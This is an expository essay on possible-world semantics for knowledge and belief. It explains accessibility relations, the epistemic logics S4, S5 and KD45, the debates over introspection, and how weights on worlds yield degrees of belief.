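# Possible-world semantics for belief and knowledge: from accessible worlds to weighted worlds

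## Possible worlds and the accessibility relation

Possible-world semantics gives an exact meaning to claims about what someone knows or believes. It starts from a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be, and separates those that an agent's information or opinion leaves open from those it excludes. The agent knows or believes whatever is true in every open world. For example, suppose someone is walking through San Francisco on a sunny day and has heard nothing about the weather in London. It is raining in London in some of the worlds open to this person and sunny there in others, but San Francisco is sunny in all of them. So the walker knows that it is sunny in San Francisco but not whether it is sunny in London. The example comes from *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of the textbook that Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi first published in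 1995.

Philosophers use the model in epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief. Computer scientists and economists use it to reason about situations where different parties have different information. In the basic model, an agent either believes something or does not. An extension gives each world a numerical weight and lets belief come in degrees. An agent believes something strongly when most of the weight on the open worlds falls on those where it is true. The extension keeps the basic model's worlds and their division into open and excluded ones.

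### Worlds and propositions

A small example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) is enough to show all the parts. Zoe would like to feed the hens in the yard, but only if there is no dog out there. Two yes-or-no questions matter to her, and they have four combinations of answers. Each combination is a world:

- w1: a hen and a dog
- w2: a hen, no dog
- w3: a dog, no hen
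- w4: neither

A third independent question would double the number of worlds to eight, and n such questions give 2ⁿ.

A proposition is the set of worlds in which a claim is true. "There is a hen in the yard" is the set {w1, w2}, and "there is a dog in the yard" is {w1, w3}. The valuation records the worlds in which each basic claim is true. Rendsvig and Symons (2019) point out in *Notes to Epistemic Logic* that listing the basic claims true at each world is equivalent.

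The sets for the basic claims determine a set for every compound claim. "There is no hen" is the complement of the hen set, {w3, w4}. "There is a hen and a dog" is the intersection of the two sets, {w1}, and "there is a hen or a dog" is their union, {w1, w2, w3}. One claim entails another when the first claim's set is contained in the second's. For example, "a hen and no dog" entails "a hen" because {w2} is contained in {w1, w2}. A claim that must be true, such as "either there is a hen or there isn't", is the set of all four worlds. Sentences with different wording can have the same set, in which case they express the same proposition in the model.

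### Accessibility and the truth clause

The accessibility relation represents Zoe's information. For each world w, it specifies which worlds her information leaves open if w is the actual world. We write R(w) for the set of these worlds.

In the story the hen clucks all the time and the dog never barks. Zoe has sharp hearing but cannot see the yard. Suppose the actual world is w2, with a hen and no dog. The clucking rules out w3 and w4, but not w1, because a silent dog would make no difference to what she hears. So R(w2) = {w1, w2}, and R(w1) is the same set for the same reason. At w3 and w4 she hears silence, which rules out a hen but not a dog, so R(w3) = R(w4) = {w3, w4}.

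| Actual world | Hen | Dog | Worlds accessible to Zoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | w1, w2 |
| w2 | yes | no | w1, w2 |
| w3 | no | yes | w3, w4 |
| w4 | no | no | w3, w4 |

The truth clause then turns accessibility into knowledge:

**An agent knows p at w if and only if p is true at every world accessible from w.**

In terms of sets, the agent knows p at w exactly when R(w) lies inside p.

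At w2, Zoe knows that there is a hen, because both worlds open to her, w1 and w2, have one. She does not know that there is a dog, because w2 has none. Nor does she know that there is no dog, although this is true at w2, because w1 has one. The model thus distinguishes "Zoe does not know that p" from "Zoe knows that not-p", a difference that people tend to blur in everyday speech.

A claim about Zoe's knowledge is true or false at each world, so it is also a proposition, and the clause applies to it again. "Zoe knows that there is a hen" is true at w1 and w2 and false at w3 and w4, so it is the set {w1, w2}. Every world in R(w2) is in that set, so at w2 Zoe knows that she knows there is a hen. From each of the four worlds, one accessible world has a dog and another has none, so "Zoe does not know whether there is a dog" is true at all four, and she knows that as well.

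These nested claims are why accessibility has to be a relation between worlds. A single list of open worlds would determine what Zoe knows about the yard at w2, but not what she would know at w1. Whether she knows at w2 that she knows depends partly on what she would know at w1.

In the hen example, accessibility sorts the worlds into two groups, {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}. Within each group, every world is accessible from every other, and no world is accessible from a world in the other group. Each group is a knowledge cell, the set of worlds that the agent cannot tell apart from the current one. "Cannot tell apart" here means that Zoe lacks the information to settle whether the yard outside has a dog in it, although she understands how a yard with a dog differs from a yard without one.

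Accessibility divides worlds into cells whenever it depends only on the agent's information, as *A Model for Knowledge* illustrates with a card game. Two players each take a card from a deck of three, A, B and C, and the third card stays face down, so there are six possible deals. For a player who holds A, two deals are open, one where her opponent has B and one where her opponent has C. Her own card determines which deals are open to her, so the six deals fall into three cells of two. In general, two worlds belong to the same cell when the agent has the same information in both, and grouping things by sameness in any respect produces groups that do not overlap.

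### False belief

No information could let Zoe distinguish a world from itself, so the actual world is always in her knowledge cell, and whatever she knows is true. Beliefs can be false, so belief needs its own accessibility relation, but its clause has the same form as the one for knowledge. An agent believes p at w if and only if p is true at every world that is belief-accessible from w. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* moves from the logic of knowledge to the logic of belief by replacing one symbol with another over the same kind of structure.

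Now suppose that a radio in the yard plays clucking all day and Zoe does not know it is there. She hears the same sound in all four worlds and takes it for a hen, so the accessible worlds for belief are w1 and w2, whichever world is actual. If the actual world is w4, the empty yard, Zoe believes that there is a hen, because there is one in both w1 and w2, but she is wrong. She has no belief either way about the dog. She also believes that she believes there is a hen, because the accessible worlds from w1 and w2 are again w1 and w2.

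Formally, the mistake is possible because w4 is not accessible from itself. If it were, nothing false at w4 could be true in all the worlds accessible from w4.

Zoe can believe something true without knowing it. Suppose the radio is playing and the actual world is w2, so that there is a hen. Zoe believes that there is one, but she would hear the same sound at w4. Her information no longer distinguishes any of the four worlds, so her knowledge cell now contains all of them, and she does not know that there is a hen. A model with one relation for knowledge and another for belief, like those the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, can represent a belief that is true by luck.

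The clause does not explain belief in more basic terms. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the usual definition, on which a world is accessible if it is compatible with what the person believes, but they explicitly leave the meaning of "compatible" largely unexplained. If accessibility is defined in terms of belief, explaining belief in terms of accessibility is circular. The problem is less serious for knowledge in cases like the card game, where the rules fix what each player has seen. For belief, the modeller has to stipulate which worlds are accessible. The model then determines which beliefs go together and what the agent believes about her own beliefs.

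### Where the model came from

The modern formal study of knowledge goes back to work that the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. *Deontic Logic*, his paper of that year on the logic of obligation (reprinted as von Wright 1957), set a family of "epistemic modes" beside necessity and possibility: the verified (what someone knows to be true), the falsified (what someone knows to be false) and the undecided. Von Wright remarked that logicians had done little with them. The three notions translate easily into possible worlds. A proposition is verified if it is true at every accessible world, falsified if it is true at none, and undecided if it is true at some and false at others. For Zoe at w2, without the radio, the proposition about the hen is verified and the one about the dog is undecided.

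The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka first spelled out how to interpret knowledge in terms of possible worlds in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Its main idea was that an attitude such as knowledge or belief divides the possibilities into those compatible with it and those incompatible with it.

Logicians studying necessity were converging on the same mathematics, several of them independently. In an earlier paper, the American logician Saul Kripke had taken a proposition to be necessary if it is true in all possible worlds. *Semantical Analysis of Modal Logic I* (Kripke 1963) made possibility relative, so that a proposition is necessary at a world if it is true at every world possible relative to that one. Replacing "necessary" with "known" gives the truth clause for knowledge. In a footnote, Kripke credits Hintikka with a similar construction for some of the same systems. Logicians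 now call a set of worlds with a relation and a valuation a Kripke model.

Kripke made a second change that matters a good deal for knowledge. The earlier paper had identified a world with an assignment of true or false to each basic claim, so no two worlds could agree on all of them. The 1963 paper dropped this, so two worlds can match in every basic claim and still differ in which worlds are accessible from them. For example, there could be two versions of w2, one in which Zoe has looked over the fence and one in which she has not. The yard is the same in both, but she knows that there is no dog only in the first.

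In economics, Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) models knowledge with partitions instead of an accessibility relation and logical formulas. Each person has a partition of the possible states, which divides them into non-overlapping cells that together cover every state. The person learns which cell contains the actual state, and knows an event exactly when the event includes that whole cell. This is the same as the truth clause when the accessibility relation sorts worlds into cells.

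A partition makes it quick to find where an agent knows an event, namely at every world whose cell lies wholly inside the event. The hen event {w1, w2} is one of Zoe's original cells, so at w1 and w2, and only there, she knows that there is a hen. The dog event {w1, w3} contains no whole cell, so she does not know at any world that there is a dog. A partition cannot represent her false belief at w4, because every world lies in its own cell.

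### How much a world contains

Hintikka came to dislike the phrase "possible worlds". Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, quotes a late paper in which Hintikka calls the usage "a symptom of intellectual megalomania" and prefers "scenarios", though Jago adds that the title of a 1975 paper suggests a more relaxed view. The complaint had a substantive basis, since the "model sets" of the 1962 book were partial descriptions rather than descriptions of whole worlds, as a reviewer of *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology* stresses in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. *Beyond knowing that* (2016), a survey of newer logics, notes the same reservation but keeps "worlds" for convenience.

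In practice, a world is only as detailed as the question requires. For example, w2 does not specify the colour of the hen or the price of eggs. It groups together every fully detailed situation in which there is a hen and no dog, so it is one cell in a coarse division of the possibilities. The cells must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility under consideration. Hintikka wrote in 1969, in a passage that Rendsvig and Symons reproduce, that the worlds at issue are the ones we can "distinguish in the part of language we use" when we ascribe the attitude. Philosophers disagree about what possible worlds are, but the truth clause works the same way whatever the answer.

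A modeller can go wrong in choosing how to describe the worlds. *A Model for Knowledge* discusses a puzzle about children who may have mud on their foreheads, each of whom can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Each world is a string of ones and zeros, with one digit for each child and 1 meaning muddy. The string leaves out whether a child is a boy or a girl because that has no bearing on the puzzle. It also leaves out the fact that all the children can see, because everyone takes this for granted and so it holds in every world of the model. If there were any doubt about one child's eyesight, the worlds would have to include it.

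The truth clause explains why. Every agent in a model knows and believes, at every world, whatever is true in all the model's worlds. The radio example has this flaw because the radio is playing in all four worlds. If "the radio is on" is added as a basic claim, it is true at w1 and w2, so Zoe believes it, although the story depends on her having no idea that it is on. Adding four worlds in which the radio is off, for a total of eight, fixes this. Wherever Zoe hears clucking, the worlds accessible to her are now the two that have a hen and no radio playing, one with a dog and one without. In the empty yard with the radio on, she then has two false beliefs, that there is a hen and that no radio is playing.

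*Knowing the Model* (2016) objects to this feature, arguing that a claim's truth throughout some set of states should not by itself give anyone knowledge of it. The paper proposes a kind of model in which a claim can be true at every possible world and still be unknown. The objection does not seem decisive to me for ordinary facts, since a modeller can always add a world where the fact is false, as in the radio example with eight worlds. A modeller cannot do this for logical truths, because they are true in every possible world.

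## Which conditions accessibility should meet for knowledge and for belief

The truth clause works with any accessibility relation. Zoe's knowledge relation sorted the four worlds into cells, whereas her belief relation, with the radio playing, led from every world to w1 and w2. The shape of the relation determines, for example, whether an agent who knows something always knows that she knows it. Logicians pair each condition on the relation with an axiom, a principle that holds for every proposition p. Kp means "the agent knows p", Bp means "the agent believes p", and ¬ means "not".

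### Conditions and axioms

| Condition | Meaning | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | Every world is accessible from itself | If Kp, then p (truth) |
| Serial | From every world, at least one world is accessible | Not both Kp and K¬p (consistency) |
| Transitive | If v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w | If Kp, then KKp (positive introspection) |
| Euclidean | If v and u are both accessible from w, then u is accessible from v | If ¬Kp, then K¬Kp (negative introspection) |

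The same pairs of axioms and conditions hold for belief, with B in place of K. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, for a given set of worlds and accessibility relation, an axiom holds under every assignment of truth values to the basic claims at those worlds if and only if the relation meets the paired condition.

Both introspection conditions can be stated in terms of R(w), the set of worlds accessible from w. Transitivity means that R(v) is a subset of R(w) for every v in R(w), so the agent has at least as much information at v as at w. The Euclidean condition means that R(w) is a subset of R(v) for every such v, so she has no more information at v than at w.

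To prove the pair for transitivity, suppose first that the relation is transitive and that the agent knows p at w, so R(w) lies inside p. For any v in R(w), R(v) lies inside R(w) and therefore inside p, so she knows p at v too. Since this holds at every v accessible from w, she knows at w that she knows p. Now suppose that the relation is not transitive, so that for some w, v and u, v is accessible from w and u from v, but u is not accessible from w. Let p be R(w). She knows p at w but not at v, because u is accessible from v and lies outside p. Since v is accessible from w, she does not know at w that she knows p.

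The proof for the Euclidean condition works the same way. If the agent does not know p at w, some u in R(w) lies outside p. The Euclidean condition puts u in R(v) for every v accessible from w, so she does not know p at any such v. So she knows at w that she does not know p. If the condition fails, some v and u are accessible from w but u is not accessible from v. Let p be R(v). She knows p at v, but not at w, because u lies outside p. Since v is accessible from w, she does not know at w that she does not know p.

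Whatever the accessibility relation, an agent who knows p and knows that p implies q also knows q, because q is true in every world where p and the implication are both true.

### S4, S5 and KD45

S4 is the logic of reflexive and transitive relations. Its axioms are truth, positive introspection and the principle about implications. S5 has truth and negative introspection, so its relations are reflexive and Euclidean, and these two conditions are enough to divide the worlds into cells. Suppose v is accessible from w. Since w is also accessible from itself, the Euclidean condition makes w accessible from v, so the relation is symmetric. If u is accessible from v, then w and u are both accessible from v, so the Euclidean condition makes u accessible from w, and the relation is transitive.

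S5 therefore implies positive introspection without assuming it as an axiom. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) gives the derivation. Suppose the agent knows p. Whatever she knows is true, so she does not know that she doesn't know p. By negative introspection, she knows this. Negative introspection also implies that if she does not know that she doesn't know p, then she knows p. The agent can draw that inference, so she knows that she knows p.

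KD45 is the usual logic of belief. It replaces the truth axiom with consistency (D) and keeps positive (4) and negative (5) introspection. In a KD45 model, the worlds accessible from any given world form a non-empty set, and exactly the same set is accessible from each of its members. The actual world may lie outside this set. Zoe's beliefs with the radio playing have this form. Halpern (2013) shows in *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty* that KD45 is also the logic of certainty, in the sense of probability 1, given one fixed assignment of probabilities. If every world has positive probability, the logic is S5 instead.

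### Against negative introspection

Few people dispute that knowledge has to be true. Consistency is a mild demand on belief, because an agent with no accessible worlds would believe everything, including contradictions. Negative introspection for knowledge is far more controversial.

Suppose that Zoe hears the radio in an empty yard, believes that there is a hen, and takes herself to know it. She does not know it, since there is no hen. If negative introspection held, she would know that she does not know it, and so would believe that she does not know it. But she also believes that she does know it. Robert Stalnaker makes the general point in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2006) that an agent with such a false belief could not know of her ignorance without having inconsistent beliefs.

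The four-world model with the radio satisfies negative introspection, but in it Zoe does not know at any world that there is a hen. She therefore believes that there is a hen and also believes that she does not know it. That state of mind is possible, but unusual for someone who has heard clucking from a henhouse all her life.

Negative introspection is more plausible where agents have a complete overview of the possibilities and of their own information. A card player who knows the rules and sees her own card can list the deals that are possible given her information, and if a claim is false in any of them, she can tell that she doesn't know it. Computer scientists and game theorists often study idealised agents of this kind, and many use S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief. The argument from false belief doesn't count against negative introspection for *belief*, because whether Zoe believes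 that there is a hen depends only on her, while whether she knows it depends partly on the yard.

Hintikka stopped at something close to S4 for a different reason. For him, the alternatives to a state are those in which the agent knows at least as much as she does now. Positive introspection holds because the agent keeps what she knows in every alternative. Negative introspection fails because, given truth and positive introspection, it requires the relation to be symmetric, and this relation is not. Suppose Zoe has heard the hen but has not looked over the fence. A state in which she has looked and found no dog is an alternative to her present one, because she has kept all her knowledge and added to it. Her present state is not an alternative to that one, because in it she does not yet know that there is no dog.

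This reading of accessibility differs from "worlds the agent cannot tell apart", since Zoe can surely tell whether she has looked over the fence. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a semantics with full possible worlds can make the relation symmetric. The disagreement between S4 and S5 is therefore partly about what the arrows between worlds represent.

### Positive introspection and the margin for error

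Hintikka returned to positive introspection in 1970, with an argument that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs. In this argument, someone's evidence for p is conclusive if no further inquiry could give her a reason to stop believing p. If her evidence left open the possibility that she does not know p, further inquiry might reveal that she does not, which would be a reason to stop believing p. So conclusive evidence must rule out that possibility. If knowledge requires conclusive evidence, anyone who knows p can know that she knows it.

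Hintikka defended positive introspection only for a very strong concept of knowledge, one that requires conclusive evidence. He attributed this concept to many philosophers but thought it problematic, because conclusive evidence leaves no point in further inquiry. Positive introspection is harder to defend for weaker concepts. According to reliabilists, for instance, knowledge is roughly true belief produced by a reliable process. Someone who has no idea whether her eyesight is reliable may then know what she sees without being able to know that she knows it.

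The philosopher Timothy Williamson gave the best-known argument against the principle in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). Dutant, in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, works through it with a tree that is 100 inches tall. Mr Magoo sees the tree from a distance and can misjudge its height by up to an inch either way. Williamson holds that knowledge has to be safe from error, and he uses this to argue for a margin-for-error principle: for every number i, if the tree is i + 1 inches tall, Magoo does not know that it is not i inches tall. Even if he judged correctly that it was not i inches, he could easily have made the same judgment about a tree that was. Suppose that Magoo has thought about his eyesight and knows the margin-for-error principle.

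1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. By positive introspection, he knows that he knows this.
3. By the margin principle, he knows that if he knows the tree is not 0 inches tall, then it is not 1 inch tall.
4. So he knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall.

The same reasoning takes Magoo from knowing that the tree is not 1 inch tall to knowing that it is not 2 inches tall, and after a hundred rounds he knows that it is not 100 inches tall. But the tree is 100 inches tall, and nobody can know something false. If his initial knowledge, his knowledge of the margin and his ability to draw simple inferences are all beyond doubt, we must give up positive introspection.

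Williamson also gives a model in which Magoo can know something without knowing that he knows it. The model has one world for each height of a tree, in whole inches, and one world is accessible from another if their heights differ by at most an inch. This relation is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. If the tree is 100 inches tall, the accessible heights are 99, 100 and 101, so Magoo knows that it is not 102 inches tall. But 102 is accessible from 101, so he does not know that he knows this. Each further "he knows that" requires the claim to hold at heights one inch further away. At 100 inches, he therefore has 99 layers of knowledge that the tree is not 0 inches tall, but not a hundredth.

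Some critics keep the margin principle and look for the mistake elsewhere in Williamson's argument. Bonnay and Égré deny that Magoo knows the principle. Dutant objects that Magoo then could not even know that his margin is at least a tenth of an inch, when it is actually an inch. *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge* (Dokic and Égré 2009) argues that Williamson conflates perceptual knowledge, which has a margin for error but no positive introspection, with reflective knowledge, which has positive introspection but no margin. This distinction blocks the argument, but it has the drawback of making "know" ambiguous.

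Others reject the principle or its use in the argument. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, points to cases where the quantity in question could not easily have been different, so the appeal to nearby errors does not apply. *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) argues that Williamson's key premise is ambiguous and, properly stated, does not support his conclusion.

Halpern's reply in *Intransitivity and Vagueness* changes what a world contains. In Dutant's version for the tree, each world specifies both the height and Magoo's estimate, and two worlds are accessible from each other if the estimate is the same. Suppose the tree is 100 inches tall and Magoo estimates 101. The heights compatible with this estimate are 100, 101 and 102, so he knows that the tree is not 99 inches tall, contrary to Williamson's principle. His knowledge is still inexact, because he can never rule out a height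 within an inch of his estimate. But accessibility divides the worlds into cells, one for each estimate, so all of S5 holds and the chain of inferences never starts.

Halpern's model assumes that Magoo has perfect access to his own estimate. Dutant drops this assumption. Suppose the tree is 100 inches tall and Magoo estimates 100. His estimate can be off by at most an inch, so he knows that the tree is not 98 inches tall. If he can also be off by an inch about what his estimate is, he may be unable to rule out that he estimated 99. With that estimate, he would not know that the tree is not 98 inches tall. So he knows that it is not 98 inches tall without knowing that he knows it.

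Williamson thinks that we lack perfect access even to our sensations. In his example, someone feels freezing cold at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon, without noticing any change from one millisecond to the next. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she must still feel cold a millisecond later, because otherwise her belief would have been too close to false to count as knowledge. If, at every moment when she felt cold, she also knew it, it would follow, millisecond by millisecond, that she still feels cold at noon. But she feels hot at noon, so at some moment she feels cold without knowing it.

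One reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Weatherson and Conee, is that feeling cold may be the same as believing that one feels cold, so the belief could not exist without the feeling. According to the encyclopedia, this may not rescue positive introspection, because people can believe that they know something without knowing it. The reply fits Magoo's estimate better than his knowledge, since an estimate need not be true. The argument from the tree therefore seems weaker to the extent that people can tell exactly what they have estimated. *Taking a chance on KK* (Goodman and Salow, 2017) draws another argument from a puzzle about objective chance and 1,000 coins.

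### How belief collapses into knowledge

Problems of another kind appear when a model contains both attitudes. Take S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief, and add two principles that connect them:

- **Knowledge implies belief:** if Kp, then Bp.
- **Conviction:** if Bp, then BKp. Whoever believes something believes that she knows it.

Each of these has some appeal, but together they make belief and knowledge the same thing. Suppose an agent believes p but does not know it.

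1. By negative introspection, she knows that she does not know p.
2. Since knowledge implies belief, she believes that she does not know p.
3. By conviction, she believes that she knows p.
4. Her beliefs are then inconsistent, which KD45 excludes.

So she cannot believe p without knowing it. Since knowledge implies belief, Bp and Kp are equivalent, and because only truths can be known, she has no false beliefs.

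"Knowledge implies belief" means that the belief-accessible worlds all lie inside the knowledge cell. Conviction requires that every world in the cell of a belief-accessible world is also belief-accessible. Together, these conditions make the belief set the whole cell. With the radio, Zoe's belief set is only {w1, w2}, in a cell of four worlds, so she lacks conviction.

Kraus and Lehmann stated the result in 1986. The proof uses only negative introspection for knowledge, consistency for belief and the two connecting principles, and van der Hoek showed in 1993 that giving up any one of these four prevents the collapse. Without conviction, a weaker result due to Voorbraak still holds: if an agent believes that she knows p, then she knows p. If she didn't know p, she would know that she didn't, and therefore believe it, so her beliefs would again be inconsistent.

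### Ways out

Giving up consistency does not help, because it allows agents who believe everything. Halpern proposed in 1996 to restrict "knowledge implies belief" to propositions that are not themselves about knowledge or belief. An agent could then know that she does not know p without believing that she does not know p, which is hard to make sense of. The serious options are to give up negative introspection or to give up conviction.

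Stalnaker keeps conviction, because by belief he means subjective certainty. He assumes S4 for knowledge, and also that agents' beliefs are consistent, that knowledge implies belief, and that agents know what they do and do not believe. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* shows that belief is then definable in terms of knowledge: an agent believes p exactly when she does not know that she does not know p.

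If she believes p, then by conviction she believes that she knows p. By consistency, she does not believe that she does not know p, and since knowledge implies belief, she does not know this either. For the other direction, if she does not believe p, she knows that she does not believe it. She can then infer, and thereby know, that she does not know p. The definition also explains why belief collapses into knowledge under negative introspection for knowledge, since anyone who does not know that she does not know p would then know p.

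The hen and the radio fit this logic well. Leave the dog out and consider the three situations in which Zoe hears clucking:

| Actual situation | Open to her knowledge | Open to her belief | Her belief that there is a hen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hen, no radio | A | A | knowledge |
| B: hen and radio | A, B, C | A | true by luck |
| C: radio, no hen | A, B, C | A | false |

In all three worlds, Zoe believes that she knows there is a hen. In C this belief is false, but she does not know that she lacks the knowledge, because A is accessible from C and in A she has it. C is not accessible from A, so the accessibility relation is not symmetric.

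Belief in Stalnaker's system obeys exactly KD45. Knowledge obeys S4.2, a logic slightly stronger than S4, in which any two worlds accessible from the same world have some accessible world in common (here, A). *Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) formalises the system in a proof assistant. Lenzen had already proposed S4.2 for knowledge in 1978, and other philosophers have defended logics between S4.2 and S5.

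If Williamson is right to reject positive introspection for knowledge, Stalnaker can drop that as well. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* proves that his remaining axioms still give KD45 for belief. But if we use the definition of belief in place of the axioms, then without positive introspection an agent can believe p and believe q without believing their conjunction.

Zoe hears the same clucking in A, B and C, but A is the only one in which she knows that there is a hen. So on this logic, knowledge depends on more than the evidence she has. *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) argues that Stalnaker's principles seem plausible only because they shift between evidence the agent has and evidence she could find. The paper distinguishes what an agent knows from what she could come to know, and defines belief in terms of both.

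Giving up conviction instead allows S5 for knowledge. This suits a weaker sense of belief, in which someone may believe that it will rain tomorrow without believing that she knows it. *A Semantics for Belief in Simplicial Complexes* (Bjorndahl and Sink, 2026) combines S5 knowledge with KD45 belief. A simplicial complex is a shape made of points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. With three agents, each world is a triangle with one corner for each agent's perspective. An agent knows whatever is true in every triangle that shares her corner. Each triangle shares its corners with itself, so whatever an agent knows is true. Representing false belief therefore requires extra structure.

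Bjorndahl and Sink give each agent her own selection of triangles. She believes whatever is true in all the selected triangles that share her corner, and in a triangle outside the selection her beliefs can be false. Each agent needs her own selection because, if they all shared one, each would have to believe that all the others' beliefs were true. The axioms are S5, KD45, "knowledge implies belief" and the principle that agents know what they believe and what they do not believe. Bjorndahl and Sink prove that these axioms yield exactly the claims that hold in all such models.

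One difficulty with the geometry is that several worlds can share a single triangle. Suppose there are three worlds that none of three agents can tell apart. One agent's beliefs leave two worlds open, and each of the others is sure of a different one of those two. Each agent has only one perspective, so there is only one triangle to represent all three worlds. Bjorndahl and Sink solve this by copying the worlds to make a nine-world model in which the same claims hold, and they show that a similar construction works for every model of this kind.

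Conviction is not an axiom of these models, so belief and knowledge remain distinct. But all the axioms that give Voorbraak's result hold, so no agent can wrongly believe that she knows something. When she believes something without knowing it, she also believes that she doesn't know it.

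## How weights on worlds give degrees of belief

At w2, Zoe hears clucking and leaves two worlds open, one with a dog and one without. The model so far is the same whether she thinks a dog is very unlikely or almost certain, but the difference matters to someone deciding whether to go out and feed the hens. Numerical weights on the worlds represent how likely she thinks each one is.

### Weights and normalisation

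A weight function assigns a nonnegative number to each world. We write L(v) for the weight of a world v and L(S) for the total weight of a set of worlds S. Different agents can have different weight functions. Suppose Zoe's gives w1, w2, w3 and w4 the weights 1, 3, 4 and 2. Only the ratios matter. For example, she finds a hen without a dog (w2) three times as likely as a hen with one (w1).

If Zoe could hear nothing, all four worlds would be open. Their total weight is 10, and the two worlds with a dog, w1 and w3, weigh 5 together, so her degree of belief in a dog would be 5/10. But she can hear, and only the worlds that her information leaves open should count:

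**An agent's degree of belief in p at w is the weight of the worlds accessible from w where p is true, divided by the weight of all worlds accessible from w.**

In symbols, D(p, w) = L(p ∩ R(w)) / L(R(w)). Dividing by L(R(w)), the total weight of the worlds in R(w), is called normalisation. Worlds outside R(w) don't affect the result, whatever weight L gives them.

| Actual world | Weight | Accessible worlds | Degree of belief in a hen | Degree of belief in a dog |
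|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1 | w1, w2 | 4/4 | 1/4 |
| w2 | 3 | w1, w2 | 4/4 | 1/4 |
| w3 | 4 | w3, w4 | 0/6 | 4/6 |
| w4 | 2 | w3, w4 | 0/6 | 4/6 |

At w2, the open worlds w1 and w2 together weigh 4, and the one with a dog weighs 1, so Zoe's degree of belief that there is a dog is 1/4. At w3, the open worlds together weigh 6, and the one with a dog weighs 4, so her degree of belief is 4/6.

In the unweighted model, Zoe learned nothing about the dog from the clucking, because each of her cells contains one world with a dog and one without. With these weights, clucking lowers her degree of belief in a dog from 1/2 to 1/4, and silence raises it to 2/3. Her belief changes even though the dog is still quiet, because she thinks that hens and dogs seldom share a yard.

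Van Eijck and Renne, in *Update, Probability, Knowledge and Belief*, summarize the definition: "Probabilities are weights normalized for epistemic partition cells." The result is the probability of p conditional on everything the agent knows at w. Research on robots with unreliable sensors uses the same ratio. *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (2018) puts the weights on situations, an approach that goes back to Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque.

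Degrees of belief defined in this way obey the axioms of probability. Both sums contain only nonnegative numbers, so no degree is negative. If p is true in every world, p ∩ R(w) equals R(w), so the degree of p is 1. If p and q are never true together, every accessible world where "p or q" is true belongs to exactly one of p and q. The weight of "p or q" is then the weight of p plus the weight of q. Dividing these weights by the same total shows that the degree of "p or q" is the degree of p plus the degree of q. The degrees of p and not-p therefore always sum to 1.

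Multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant c leaves the degrees of belief unchanged, because c cancels in cL(p ∩ R(w)) / cL(R(w)). *Implementation of Model Checking for EPL* (2013), which describes a program for evaluating claims in such models, therefore treats two weight functions as equivalent when one is a constant multiple of the other.

When accessibility sorts the worlds into cells, we can even rescale each cell separately. If we halve the weights of w3 and w4, Zoe's weights become 1, 3, 2 and 1, and every degree in the table stays the same. The only figure that changes is the one for a Zoe who could hear nothing, which goes from 5/10 to 3/7. Ratios between worlds in different cells therefore don't affect what she believes at any of the four worlds. They represent how she would compare those worlds if she lacked the information that separates them.

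### When the ratio has no value

The definition fails if the accessible worlds have a total weight of zero. Suppose Zoe gave zero weight to both worlds with a hen and then heard clucking. Her degree of belief in a dog would be 0/0. Definitions of this kind therefore exclude this case. For example, *Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics* (2026) normalises the weights of a logic program's possible worlds on the assumption that at least one weight is nonzero.

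The total can also be infinite. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and there is one world for each number of tosses this might take. If every world has weight 1, the degree of belief that it takes an even number is infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined. If the world with n tosses has weight 1/2ⁿ, the total is 1 and the even numbers get 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ..., which is 1/3. No equal weighting works for an infinite list of accessible worlds, because the total is infinite if the common weight is positive and zero if that weight is zero.

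The total weight only has to be finite within each set of accessible worlds. If the worlds are 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with weight 1, and the agent's sets of accessible worlds are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, the total weight of all the worlds is infinite, but every degree of belief still has a value.

### Positive weights and an accessibility relation

So far there are two ways to exclude a world, by making it inaccessible or by giving it zero weight, but only one is needed. *Epistemic Probability Logic Simplified* (van Eijck and Schwarzentruber, 2014) keeps the accessibility relation and requires every weight to be positive. The relation is an equivalence relation, so it divides the worlds into cells, and each cell must have a finite total weight. The total is never zero, because the actual world's cell always contains the actual world, which has positive weight.

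Their worlds form a finite or countable set, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Certainty, or degree of belief 1, then coincides with truth at all accessible worlds. The degree of p is 1 exactly when the accessible worlds where p is false weigh nothing in total. A sum of positive numbers is zero only if it has no terms, so there are no such worlds. (With uncountably many worlds, some may have to carry zero weight without being impossible.)

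Certainty thus has the same truth clause as knowledge, and van Eijck and Schwarzentruber equate the two. It also follows that the weights don't affect what the agent is certain of. Zoe is certain at w2 that there is a hen, and uncertain about the dog, whatever positive weights she has. The report on model checking proves this as a "Certainty Theorem". If we delete the weights from a model and read "is certain" as "knows", every claim built from plain facts and the agents' certainties keeps its truth value at every world.

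Certainty in this design obeys S5. This follows from the results about knowledge, but we can also derive it from the weights. If p is false at w, then not-p has a positive degree at w, because w is accessible from itself and has positive weight. The degree of p at w is then below 1, so an agent can be certain only of truths.

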